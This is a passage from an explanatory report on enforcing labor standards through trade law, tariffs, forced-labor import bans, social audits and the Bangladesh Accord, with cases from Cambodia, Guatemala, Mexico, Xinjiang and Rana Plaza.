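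The exception for human health is a weaker basis for the ban. It clearly lets a country keep out asbestos, which harms people inside its borders, but the rugs don't harm the people who buy them. The country would have to argue that it may protect the health of children abroad. That argument would be easier to make if the ban covered only rugs that children made in dangerous conditions, such as weaving in dust or with toxic dyes, rather than all rugs made by children under 14.

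Under either exception, the country must show that the ban is necessary. Judges would weigh how much the ban helped against how much trade it blocked, and ask whether a milder measure, such as a label, would do as well. An exporter could argue that the children would move to farms or workshops that sell within the exporting country. The country imposing the ban might reply that its own citizens should not have to take part in the trade, an argument that had some success in the seal case.

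The ban must also be fair in practice. After the shrimp case, the importing country would be unwise to reject every rug from a country with weak child labor laws, because some factories there may employ only adults. It would need to give exporters time to adapt and a reasonable way to prove that adults made their rugs. It should apply the same rule at home. If the United States banned vegetables picked by foreign 12-year-olds, exporters could point out that American law lets children of that age pick vegetables outside school hours with a parent's consent.

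A carefully designed ban would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge, but nobody can be sure. Zandvliet found that no dispute over trade restrictions based on unfair labor standards had ever reached a GATT or WTO panel. ILAW Network proposes that WTO members formally declare that public morals include the ILO's fundamental rights. That would need a three-quarters majority, including many of the countries that opposed a social clause.

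### Rulings that a loser can block

Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals. The United States has blocked new appointments, arguing that the judges exceeded their authority. Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can decide. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States and India have not joined.

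Suppose the United States banned Indian rugs because children had made some of them, and a panel found that the ban unfairly spared rugs from a favored ally. If the United States appealed, it could keep the ban, and India could not get WTO approval to retaliate. The United States similarly avoided being bound by the tuna rulings under GATT. The conditions that judges set in the shrimp and seal cases still guide governments that want to follow the rules, but they protect exporters much less from a powerful importer that does not.

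This makes it easier for a large country to penalize bad labor practices abroad, and also to use them as an excuse for protection. Such a country can restrict trade without anyone's approval, roughly as Uruguay proposed in Havana. In 2026, for example, the United States announced tariffs on countries that it said had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. Small countries have less to gain from this freedom, because few exporters would change their labor practices to keep access to a small market.

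## Do trade penalties improve labor practices?

The United States imposed its forced-labor tariffs in July 2026 on its own authority rather than through the WTO. Whether such penalties help workers depends a good deal on whom they hurt and how soon. A penalty may fall on a whole country because of abuses at a few factories, or come so late that the workers who complained have found other jobs. Governments have mainly used four instruments against labor practices abroad.

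| Instrument | Who starts it | Who pays | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade preference | The importing government | An industry or a whole country | Cambodia: 18 months from EU investigation to higher tariffs |
| Labor chapter in a trade agreement | One government against another, often at unions' request | The other state, if anyone | Guatemala: nine years from complaint to ruling; South Korea: two |
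| Rapid response mechanism | Anyone may petition, but a government decides | One factory | Usually months |
| Forced-labor import ban | Customs officials, often on a tip from campaigners | A producer and its customers | Goods stop at once; lifting a ban can take a year or more |

### Cambodia's bonus and its loss

A trade preference is usually a lower tariff that a government grants to chosen countries and can withdraw. Cambodia's 1999 deal with the United States used quotas instead. It limited American imports of twelve kinds of Cambodian clothing, but the United States could raise the limits by up to 14 percent a year if working conditions in the industry substantially complied with Cambodian law and international standards. The two governments later extended the deal to the end of 2004.

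The reward went to the country as a whole, which created a collective action problem among its factories. If the reward were worth $150,000 a year to each of 200 factories, one that saved $50,000 by cheating on overtime would still receive its share as long as the others complied. Cambodia's government therefore gave quotas only to factories that agreed to inspections. The ILO began inspecting in 2001 and eventually publicly named factories that had not fixed their problems.

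The United States refused Cambodia the quota bonus in late 1999, then granted 9 percent during 2000 and raised it to 14 percent by 2004. Compliance rose, although inspectors found it easier to improve pay records and fire exits than union rights. The incentive disappeared when the international quota system for clothing ended on January 1, 2005. Cambodia's exports still grew, and its government kept the inspections compulsory for exporters, although many people had expected buyers to move to China and factories to lower their standards.

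In late 2006 the ILO also stopped naming factories. Ang, Brown, Dehejia and Robertson used the inspection records in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012) and found that improvement slowed once the naming stopped, but that factories did not generally return to their old practices. Factories that supplied reputation-conscious brands complied more. The bonus may thus have started improvements that other pressures sustained. However, it did not protect workers from the state. In January 2014, security forces killed at least four people during a strike over garment wages.

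The EU's pressure on Cambodia was less successful. Under its Everything But Arms scheme, the EU charges no tariffs on imports from the poorest countries, except on weapons. It opened a formal investigation of Cambodia in February 2019, mainly because the government had dissolved the largest opposition party and was suppressing critics and unions. In August 2020 it restored tariffs on some clothes and shoes, all travel goods and sugar, which made up about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, or €1 billion a year.

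Cambodia had by then amended its union law and dropped charges against some union leaders. But the opposition party stayed banned, and in 2023 a court sentenced its leader, Kem Sokha, to 27 years. To earn the American bonus, factories had to spend some money, and they got more orders in return. The EU asked the ruling party to risk losing power, but the tariffs fell on garment companies and their workers, who could not make the political changes the EU wanted. The pandemic hit the garment industry the same year the tariffs began, so it is hard to say how much the tariffs cost Cambodia.

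### Guatemala and South Korea

A labor chapter in a trade agreement turns labor standards into obligations that one government can enforce against another. The agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic barred each country from persistently failing to enforce its own labor laws "in a manner affecting trade."

In April 2008, Guatemalan unions and the American union federation AFL-CIO complained that Guatemala let employers dismiss union members illegally. The US government asked for talks in 2010 and for an arbitration panel in 2011, then suspended the case while Guatemala tried an 18-point plan to improve enforcement. In June 2017, the panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to make employers at eight workplaces obey court orders concerning 74 dismissed workers. But it also required evidence that each failure had given an employer a competitive advantage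 in trade between the countries, and it found such an advantage at only one company. That was not enough to show a sustained or recurring failure, so the United States lost.

The phrase limited the agreement to its purpose, fair trade, but it made the case very hard to prove. Suppose a shirt factory with $8 million in exports dismisses eleven organizers and ignores an order to pay them $40,000. It has saved the $40,000 and probably kept its wages down, but most of the evidence for the second, larger advantage is in the company's own books. Workers who know about it may fear for their safety, and in the actual case American lawyers had to withhold many witnesses' names.

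If the United States had won and Guatemala had then failed to comply, the usual penalty would have been a fine of at most about $15 million a year, paid by the Guatemalan state rather than the employers and spent on improving labor enforcement in Guatemala. When the United States, Mexico and Canada revised their own trade agreement in 2019, they kept the requirement that a failure to meet labor obligations affect trade, but a panel must now presume that it does unless the accused government shows otherwise.

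The EU's case against South Korea could not lead to a penalty. Their trade agreement, in effect since 2011, commits both sides to respect the right to organize and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions. The EU asked for formal talks in December 2018, and three experts reported in January 2021. They rejected South Korea's argument that the commitments covered only labor issues connected with trade, so the EU did not have to show who had gained a competitive advantage. They found that South Korean law wrongly excluded some self-employed and dismissed workers from unions. But they accepted that the government had made just enough effort to ratify the conventions.

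South Korea had changed its union law a month before the report, and it ratified three more fundamental conventions in April 2021. The EU had obtained more without a penalty than the United States had with one. But the governments they brought cases against were very different. South Korea's president had campaigned in 2017 on ratifying the conventions, and the case gave him an argument against opponents at home. He might have succeeded anyway. Such a case seems most useful where the government already wants to act, or at least doesn't mind being pushed.

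### One factory at a time

The United States and Mexico tried to fix the problems of the Guatemala case with a rapid response mechanism, which took effect with their new trade agreement in July 2020. The mechanism covers the right to form unions and bargain collectively at single workplaces, mostly in manufacturing, mining and services. Anyone can send a petition to the US government, which has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is good enough. It can then ask Mexico to investigate within 45 days. The two governments then try to agree on a plan to repair the damage, and if they cannot, the dispute goes to a panel. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods. If the violation continues, the factory can lose its tariff preference, and repeat offenders can lose access to the American market.

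The first case concerned a General Motors truck plant in Silao, where officials had found destroyed ballots in a vote on the old union's contract. The United States asked for a review in May 2021. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union in February 2022 and won an 8.5 percent raise that May. In the Guatemala case, formal talks between governments began more than two years after the unions' complaint.

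By the end of 2024, the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times, most often against makers of cars and car parts. Companies typically reinstated dismissed workers, gave them back pay or allowed new union votes. The US government counted tens of thousands of workers at the affected workplaces, but pay and conditions may have changed little for many of them.

The mechanism has also failed in some cases. VU Manufacturing, a car-parts company near the Texas border, was the subject of two cases and closed in 2023. The first case to reach a panel concerned a strike that began in 2007 at the San Martín mine, and in 2024 the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction. A few dozen cases can directly reach only a small share of Mexico's exporters, so the mechanism's wider effect depends on how many other exporters fear facing a case.

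Changes to Mexican law gave the mechanism unusual help. Mexico rewrote its labor code in 2019, created new labor courts and required workers to vote on existing union contracts. The United States set aside $180 million to support this work, but canceled most of its foreign labor grants in 2025. The mechanism is also lopsided, because Mexico can use it against an American factory only if that factory is already subject to an enforced order of the US National Labor Relations Board. A country with less to lose from exclusion might not have agreed to such terms.

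The trade agreement was due for its first joint review on July 1, 2026. If the governments do not agree to extend it, it still lasts until 2036, with a review every year, though any of them can leave with six months' notice. Goods that qualified under the agreement were exempt from the July 2026 tariffs, according to *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. This probably strengthens the mechanism's threat, because a factory that lost its preference would now owe the additional 10 percent that applies to other Mexican goods on top of the ordinary tariff.

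### Stopping goods at the border

An import ban on goods made with forced labor can also target a single producer, but it does not need the consent of the producer's government. The United States has had one since 1930. The original law exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, which let in almost everything. *The Future of Forced Labor*, a law review note, reports that customs officials blocked no imports from 2000 to 2015. Congress removed the exemption in 2015 and then increased funding for enforcement, according to *Section 301 Investigation* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing.

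U.S. officials can now hold shipments when they have evidence that reasonably indicates forced labor. In July 2020 they blocked imports of gloves from two subsidiaries of Top Glove, a Malaysian company that is one of the world's largest rubber glove makers. Its migrant workers had gone into debt to pay recruiters for their jobs. The company paid them more than $30 million and improved their housing, and the United States lifted the ban in September 2021. Top Glove could end the penalty through its own actions, unlike the garment makers affected when Cambodia lost its trade preferences.

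Officials often cannot get such evidence. In *Make the Forced Labor 301 Tariffs a Win for Workers*, Castro (2026), a former American trade official, recalls a fisher whose friend had worked for months on a vessel that never called at a port. The friend fell ill and died without proper treatment, and the fisher had to keep the body in the freezer with the catch. No labor inspector could have visited that ship. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the government has put Uyghurs and other minorities into forced-labor programs, independent inspectors cannot talk freely to workers.

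The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in effect since June 2022, reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labor unless the importer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it does not. If nobody can find out who picked the cotton in a shirt from Xinjiang, the act keeps the shirt out, whereas the older law would let it in because officials have no evidence against it.

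The presumption applies only if officials know that the cotton came from Xinjiang, and an importer may conceal this or not know it. Customs figures show that much of the merchandise stopped under the act, by value, came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. These goods were often electronics, such as solar panels, that could contain Xinjiang materials. Some solar manufacturers had moved to those countries years earlier to avoid American tariffs, so the figures do not prove that producers moved goods through them to avoid the act.

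There is better evidence that long supply chains hide banned parts. *Section 301 Tariffs are Increasing Pressure on the Trade of Goods* (Olivieri, 2026), an article for a group that promotes American manufacturing, describes a Senate staff investigation of a Chinese parts maker linked to Uyghur forced labor. The company's parts had reached BMW, Volkswagen and Jaguar Land Rover through other suppliers. BMW received written confirmation of the connection in January 2024 but kept importing the parts until April.

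Olivieri also reports that goods stopped under the act were worth about $471 million in the last four months of the 2022 fiscal year, $1.42 billion in 2023, $1.77 billion in 2024 and only $186 million in 2025. Olivieri treats falling imports as a sign that the act works, but attributes the fall in stopped shipments to weak enforcement. Stopped shipments may have fallen because importers cleaned up their supply chains, because they hid them better, or because officials checked less. The drop of about 90 percent in one year seems too sudden for cleaner supply chains to explain all of it.

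Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Companies May Get Help on Forced Labor Detentions from Court Ruling* notes companies' complaints that officials seldom explain why they have held a shipment or how to get it released. Judges have begun to demand fuller explanations. In September 2025, the US Court of International Trade threw out a forced-labor finding against Kingtom, an aluminum producer in the Dominican Republic, because customs had offered conclusions without specific evidence (Crowell & Moring's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer* (2025)). In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2026), the same court sent a decision under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act back to the officials who had made it. A company needs to know the accusation to answer it, but disclosing details of the evidence might identify a worker who spoke out.

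The EU adopted its own ban on goods made with forced labor in 2024, and it applies from December 14, 2027. The ban covers imports, exports and goods made inside the EU, so it should be easier to defend under the WTO's rules against discrimination. But the law contains no presumption about Xinjiang or any other region, so the authorities must establish that forced labor was used, although they may rely on the available facts if a company or government refuses to cooperate. It is doubtful that the EU can keep out many goods from places its investigators cannot visit.

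### Tariffs on countries without a ban

If only one country bans goods made with forced labor, producers can keep one supply chain for that country and a cheaper one for everyone else, or ship the goods through a third country to hide their origin. *Can Tariffs Actually Reduce Forced Labor?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that both tactics become harder as more countries adopt bans. The match convention of 1906 spread import bans by treaty, and in 2026 the United States tried to spread them with tariffs.

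In March, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating 60 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows penalties for unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. It reasoned that forced labor artificially lowers companies' costs, helping them take customers from American exporters in countries that admit their goods. In June, it concluded that 54 of the economies had no effective ban on importing goods made with forced labor. The other six, including Canada, Mexico and the EU, had bans but did not enforce them well enough, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The EU's ban was not due to take effect for another eighteen months.

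The tariffs took effect on July 24. USTR (2026) set the rate at 10 percent for economies that had a ban, had promised one in a trade agreement, or had partial restrictions, and at 12.5 percent for most others. By USTR's count, the 60 economies supply 99.4 percent of American imports, though many products are exempt from the tariffs.

*Will There Be Further Adjustments to the Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026) reports that Cambodia, Guatemala, Honduras, India, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago responded by imposing bans between the June proposal and the final decision, and that Jordan promised one. The NYU center counted 13 bans worldwide by late July, up from three. A ban lowers the tariff by 2.5 percentage points, which could matter to a clothing exporter with thin margins, and Sri Lanka's exports now face a lower tariff than Vietnam's. But the reduction is a small reward for a government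 that wants its exporters to pay nothing. If a country sells the United States $1 billion of non-exempt goods a year, passing a ban reduces the tariff bill from $125 million to $100 million.

To remove the other $100 million, a country must convince USTR that it enforces its ban effectively. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that the government has published no benchmarks for this, and Section 301 sets out no process for lowering the rates. USTR believes that only the United States has met the standard so far. A government can therefore earn a modest, fairly predictable reward by passing a law, but the reward for enforcing it is much less certain. Small developing countries may also lack the staff to investigate foreign supply chains, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that they could fully implement a ban in under a year. Some may instead copy American decisions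 about which goods to stop.

The tariff rates don't closely match how much forced labor a country has or how much it does to stop it. Norway and New Zealand face the same 12.5 percent tariff as China. Iraq and Libya have some of the highest rates of forced labor in the world, but could qualify for the lower tariff by banning other countries' goods, without protecting workers at home.

Concessions to large trading partners can outweigh the reward for a ban. The new tariff only brings the total up to 10 percent for the EU and Taiwan, and up to 12.5 percent for Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Most other economies pay it on top of the ordinary tariff. A non-exempt product with an ordinary tariff of 4 percent therefore faces a total tariff of 14 percent if it comes from Britain, which is in the lower-rate group, but 12.5 percent if it comes from Japan, which is in the higher-rate group.

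### The case against the tariffs

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs on nearly all trading partners. President Donald Trump replaced many of those tariffs with a 10 percent tariff under another law, which limited it to 150 days. The forced-labor tariffs began the minute that tariff expired. Officials had said they wanted to avoid a "tariff holiday," according to Holland & Knight.

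Critics therefore call forced labor a pretext. Their view is supported by the fact that passing a ban removes only a fifth of the higher tariff. American steelworkers, manufacturers and farmers praised the measure on USTR's website, and many of them would gain from a tariff on their foreign competitors whatever its official purpose. But both parties had worked for years to spread import bans, starting with the 2018 agreement with Canada and Mexico. *A Global Forced Labor Import Regime Is Emerging*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the tariffs could bring lasting gains for workers whatever the motive. That is possible, but it depends on whether governments enforce bans they passed in a few weeks to please an important customer.

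Small businesses sued within days. One complaint alleges that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, "determined the tariff rates first" and assembled findings about each economy afterward (Axios' *Small businesses launch new Trump tariff challenge*, 2026). Twenty-five states sued on August 3 (International Trade Insights' *Court of International Trade (CIT)*). The challengers say the law requires specific findings about how each country's practices burden American commerce. The administration replies that it properly investigated all 60 economies and found that each warranted a tariff.

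Three judges of the Court of International Trade heard the case on September 30 (Knauth, *US trade court to weigh challenge to Trump’s forced labor tariffs*, 2026) and appear not to have ruled by early December. Even if the challengers win, the tariffs might still apply to other importers. In May, the court found the temporary 10 percent tariff invalid but ordered relief only for the importers who had sued, and an appeals court then suspended that relief (Cooley, *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending*, 2026).

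If the tariffs do fall, the new bans will remain law until governments repeal them, but exporters will no longer gain a tariff cut from enforcement. Several countries had promised bans in return for relief from the emergency tariffs. After the Supreme Court struck down those tariffs, some trading partners said they would honor such deals, and others questioned whether the deals were still valid.

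## Can buyers enforce standards that governments do not?

A clothing brand that dislikes how a foreign factory treats its workers can stop placing orders there. It needs no tariff or customs ruling, and WTO rules bind governments, not private buyers. Most large brands have therefore written codes of conduct that suppliers must accept to win orders. These codes cover matters such as child labor, working hours and fire exits, and the brands check compliance through private inspections called social audits. GBH's *Factory Audits and Safety Don't Always Go Hand in Hand* (2013) traces the auditing business to the sweatshop scandals of the 1990s and reports that Walmart alone commissioned more than 9,800 factory inspections in 2011.

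### Who pays the auditor

Auditors typically spend one to a few days at a factory. They walk the production floor, check pay and time records, interview some workers and list the violations they find. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, cites a study of one supplier that produced for 70 brands. In nearly half the cases, the brand made the factory pay for its own audit, which cost $645 to $3,700.

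A factory that pays for an audit can look for a lenient auditor. The owner of one auditing firm told Human Rights Watch that suppliers ask whether the firm is strict or flexible, and mention that 50 or 100 audits might follow. Brands can also press for lenient audits. An auditor in Myanmar submitted more than 20 findings about a factory, and her supervisor cut them to nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass. Auditing firms thus have their own collective action problem, because a firm that takes three days and interviews workers at home costs more than one that takes a day, and its clients may like the results less.

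After a failed audit, the auditor can only recommend corrections to whoever paid for the audit. The brand decides whether to press the factory, help with the cost of corrections or stop buying from it, and often it does none of these. strategy+business describes a study of one apparel company with more than 1,000 suppliers. Of those in East Asia, 72 percent had broken health or overtime rules. The company rarely punished factories for violations or rewarded them for good conduct, and managers knew it was unlikely to pull out once it had placed an order. The threat of losing orders can work when factories believe it. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* cites research on Gap's suppliers in which a failing grade improved compliance if it came with a threat to cut orders.

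### Nike's grades

Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, persuaded Nike to share its audit records. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) covered more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Nike's own specialists, rather than cheap outside auditors, carried out the main audit, which took 48 hours, covered more than 80 items and produced a score out of 100.

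An earlier version of the study by Locke and his coauthors reports that the average score rose from 65 on the first audit to 70 on the second, although only 117 factories had a second one. Nike's local staff also gave each factory a grade from A to D, based on everything they knew about it. Of 763 factories with more than one grade, 36 percent got worse, 42 percent stayed the same and 22 percent improved.

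Some of Nike's compliance managers suggested that suppliers may have learned to prepare documents and coach workers for the audit, but without deceiving the local staff. Nike had also become more demanding, so some factories may have received lower grades for unchanged conditions. Either way, the records show little sign of the steady improvement that monitoring was supposed to bring.

Factories did better in countries with stronger legal institutions and when Nike's production staff visited more often. Some of these staff helped factories schedule work and reduce defects, which made excessive overtime less necessary; compliance checks did not explain the improvement. *Production Goes Global, Compliance Stays Local* (2015), a later study of Hewlett-Packard's suppliers, found that a factory's country predicted compliance better than repeated audits did. Locke had initially hoped to identify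 the best private programs for companies to copy, but he concluded that improving labor standards was ultimately a public responsibility, according to Chasman and Cohen (2013), who edited a debate on his work.

### What makes auditors record fewer violations

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. The company had audited every factory at least twice, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

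| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---:|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more (6%) |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
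| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more (not statistically significant) |

Each effect is small, but if they multiply, an all-male team paid by the factory, with a returning member, would record roughly a sixth fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer. The study could only compare auditors with one another, however, and nearly all of them may miss some abuses. When the auditing company ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh, 30 percent said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Human Rights Watch reports that the company's audits in the same period recorded inhumane treatment, a broader category, in 0.18 percent of cases.

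Workers have good reason to keep quiet in front of an auditor. Managers in several countries have told them that the factory would lose its orders and they would lose their jobs if the report was bad. Consultants also help factories forge time records and, for the day of the visit, clear blocked exits and unlock doors.

### Rana Plaza

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but garment factories upstairs called their workers back in.

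Auditors had visited at least two of those factories. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, a few months earlier, according to *Textile industry certificates more for show than safety* by the Clean Clothes Campaign, which lobbies for garment workers. A member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an auditing scheme that many brands used, had commissioned the audit under the scheme's rules (ECCHR's *More for show than safety*). The Clean Clothes Campaign says that TÜV Rheinland's report said the building had "good construction quality", and that the French company Bureau Veritas missed obvious building violations at another factory.

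A social auditor is not a structural engineer and, with a checklist and two days, might reasonably have missed a weak column. But a buyer who read that the construction was good had less reason to send an engineer. In 2016 survivors and human rights groups complained about the Phantom Apparel audit to a German government office that hears complaints under international guidelines for companies (Human Rights Watch, 2018). Such offices can mediate but cannot order anyone to pay.

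### A contract between brands and unions

Three weeks after the collapse, brands and unions began signing the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. A committee ran the program, with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the ILO. The program worked in six steps.

1. Each brand listed all its Bangladeshi suppliers and helped pay for the program in proportion to how much it bought there, up to $500,000 a year.
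2. The committee appointed a chief inspector who worked for no brand, union or factory. It could not interfere with inspections or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
3. The inspector sent each report to the factory, the brands and workers' representatives within two weeks, and published it within six.
4. Brands had to require repairs by a fixed deadline and negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. They could do so through prices, loans or direct payments.
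5. If a factory refused to take part, its brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
6. If a union thought a brand was breaking the contract, the committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

Brands also had to make factories respect workers' right to refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe, a right that might have saved many lives at Rana Plaza.

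The fifth step made the threat of losing orders much stronger. Esbenshade (2012), in *Review of Private Regulation*, notes that a single brand rarely buys most of what a factory makes. Suppose a factory earns $300,000 a year from ten equal buyers and needs repairs costing $200,000. If one buyer leaves, the factory loses $30,000 a year and may soon find another buyer. If seven of the ten have signed the Accord and all must leave, it loses $210,000 a year, more than the repairs cost. The contract also held the signatory brands to the same minimum standard, since none of them could save money by staying with a cheaper factory that refused repairs.

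The Accord still relied partly on governments because of the sixth step. Bangladesh's labor inspectors were weak, but a union could ask a Swedish or British court to enforce an award against a brand based in that country.

### The North American alternative

Alford (2013) noted in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* that H&M, Tesco and Marks & Spencer were among the first to sign, while Walmart and Gap did not. Gap had already declined a binding safety agreement in October 2012 and kept its own monitoring. Boudreau attributes the American retailers' refusal to the unions' role and to binding arbitration. Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly North American, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

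| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 brands at first, 220 by July 2015 | 29 brands and retailers |
| Role of unions | Signed the contract and shared control | Did not sign |
| Factory that refused repairs | Its Accord brands had to stop buying | Lost orders from all members |
| Brand that broke its promises | Unions could take it to arbitration | Unions could not |
| What came next | New agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | Closed in December 2018; 22 members joined a successor, Nirapon |

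The Alliance could still be tough on factories. It covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers, and suspended 179. The two schemes differed mainly in who could hold the brands to their promises. Together they covered 60 to 70 percent of Bangladesh's garment industry, and the government was responsible for the rest.

### Did factories become safer?

By the Accord's own count, its engineers had inspected about 1,600 factories by the time the first contract ended in May 2018, and the factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections. That is a much better record than Nike's. However, the count gives a missing exit sign the same weight as an overloaded column, and factories may have left the most expensive repairs until last. Building safety is also easier to inspect than most labor standards, because a manager can't hide a building's columns for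 a day the way he can hide a child worker or a false time record.

The best evidence on private enforcement comes from a randomized experiment by Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, on one part of the Alliance's program. A 2013 law required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee of managers and workers. Where the government alone checked compliance, only 210 of 1,549 factories had formed a committee by mid-2017, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*.

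Boudreau worked with 84 Alliance factories that already had a committee, at least on paper. She randomly chose 41 to enter an enforcement program in 2017, while the other 43 waited. The Alliance trained committee members, approved a plan for each committee and monitored it for six months. Factories had to send evidence within days of each required activity, and repeated failures moved a factory closer to suspension.

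About five months after the first visit, 56 percent of the factories in the program had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of the others. Overall compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher, enough to move a factory from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. Safety conditions and awareness improved by 0.16 standard deviations, and the share of workers visiting factory clinics fell by about 15 percent. Boudreau found no sign that wages or employment fell, and could rule out all but a small loss of productivity.

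The gains were concentrated in well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied, perhaps because the program had raised their hopes. By the third visit, about ten months after the first, compliance was still higher but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. J-PAL suggests that the waiting factories had begun to prepare for their turn.

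The Alliance helped pay for the study but had no right to review or block it. The experiment tested extra enforcement at factories that the Alliance was already supervising, so it did not measure the effect of the building inspections. It also could not test whether committees prevent deaths, because none of the factories had a fatal accident during the study.

### Who paid for the repairs?

Brands paid for the Accord's inspections, but factory owners had to arrange and often finance the repairs. Many complained that buyers demanded safer buildings without paying more for clothes. The contract required brands to make repairs financially feasible, but it set no price or share of the cost. Factory owners were not parties to it, so only the unions could take a brand to arbitration for failing to help. Outsiders could not easily check whether a brand had helped, because the Accord published a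 list of factories but kept secret which brands bought from each.

Brands that shared a factory also each had reason to leave the cost of a remedy to the others. In another case Human Rights Watch describes, investigators told 46 brands about migrant workers at Malaysian garment factories who had gone into debt to pay recruitment fees. Thirty-four brands agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money.

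The unions brought two arbitration cases in 2016 over whether the brands had made suppliers meet repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that let the suppliers cover the cost (IndustriALL, *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*). One brand settled in December 2017. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers (IndustriALL). The tribunal closed both cases that July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), and the brands' names remain confidential. The cases showed that unions could make a brand pay, but because both ended in settlements, no arbitrator ruled on how much help a brand owed its suppliers.

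The Accord did not cover wages, except that factories had to keep paying workers for up to six months while they closed for repairs. A factory could therefore pass every inspection and still pay workers too little to live on. Brands that never signed, such as Walmart, could benefit without contributing by buying from factories that Accord brands had made safe. Factories that Accord brands dropped could look for customers among the non-signers. Factories could also send work to subcontractors that no inspector knew about.

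### After 2018

More than 190 brands signed a second Accord in 2018 that committed them to hand over the work to a Bangladeshi organization. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over inspections in June 2020. Factory owners help govern it alongside brands and unions, which may make owners more willing to cooperate but also makes the inspectors less independent than they were in 2013. Brands still have a binding contract with the unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

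In September 2021 an International Accord replaced the Bangladeshi one, so that brands and unions could extend the program to other countries. They extended it first to Pakistan, in January 2023. A fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi had killed more than 250 workers in 2012, three weeks after the factory received a certificate for good working conditions. The Pakistani agreement was due to expire at the end of 2025, but brands and unions renewed it, and it will extend automatically to the end of 2029 (Just Style).

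By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the International Accord, the most for any version of the agreement. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that together employ over 3.4 million workers (International Accord, 2026). The brands have promised similar programs elsewhere if feasibility studies support them, but the program still operates only in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

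## Where does a banned labor practice go?

Bangladeshi factories could keep some work away from the Accord's inspectors by subcontracting it. Work can also move to firms too small for the law to cover, to workers' homes, or to the informal sector, where businesses are unregistered and workers rarely have contracts.

Inspectors miss each of these for a different reason. If a law applies to firms with at least ten workers, an owner with twelve can legally avoid it by splitting them between two shops. Homes are hard to enter, and a family that depends on the work may not want an inspector's help. A subcontractor may be breaking the law, but the firm that placed the order can say it did not know. Informal businesses are not on inspectors' lists of workplaces to visit. Making one garment can involve several of these practices, for example when an unregistered subcontractor sends shirts to women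 who sew the buttonholes at home.

The ILO estimates that about 58 percent of the world's workers, or some two billion people, are in informal employment. The ILO and UNICEF estimate that about 138 million children were in child labor in 2024, down from 160 million in 2020. Of the 2024 total, 54 million did hazardous work, and about three-fifths worked in agriculture, which laws written for factories seldom reach.

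### British workshops and home workers

Cotton spinning could not easily leave the mills, because nobody at home could compete with a steam engine. But tailoring, lace finishing and box making could be done at home, since they needed only hand tools or a sewing machine. When Parliament extended the factory laws to most large manufacturers in 1867, it generally covered only those with at least 50 workers. A separate Act set looser rules for smaller workshops and left local authorities to enforce them. Most authorities did little, and in 1871 Parliament made the factory inspectors responsible for enforcement instead.

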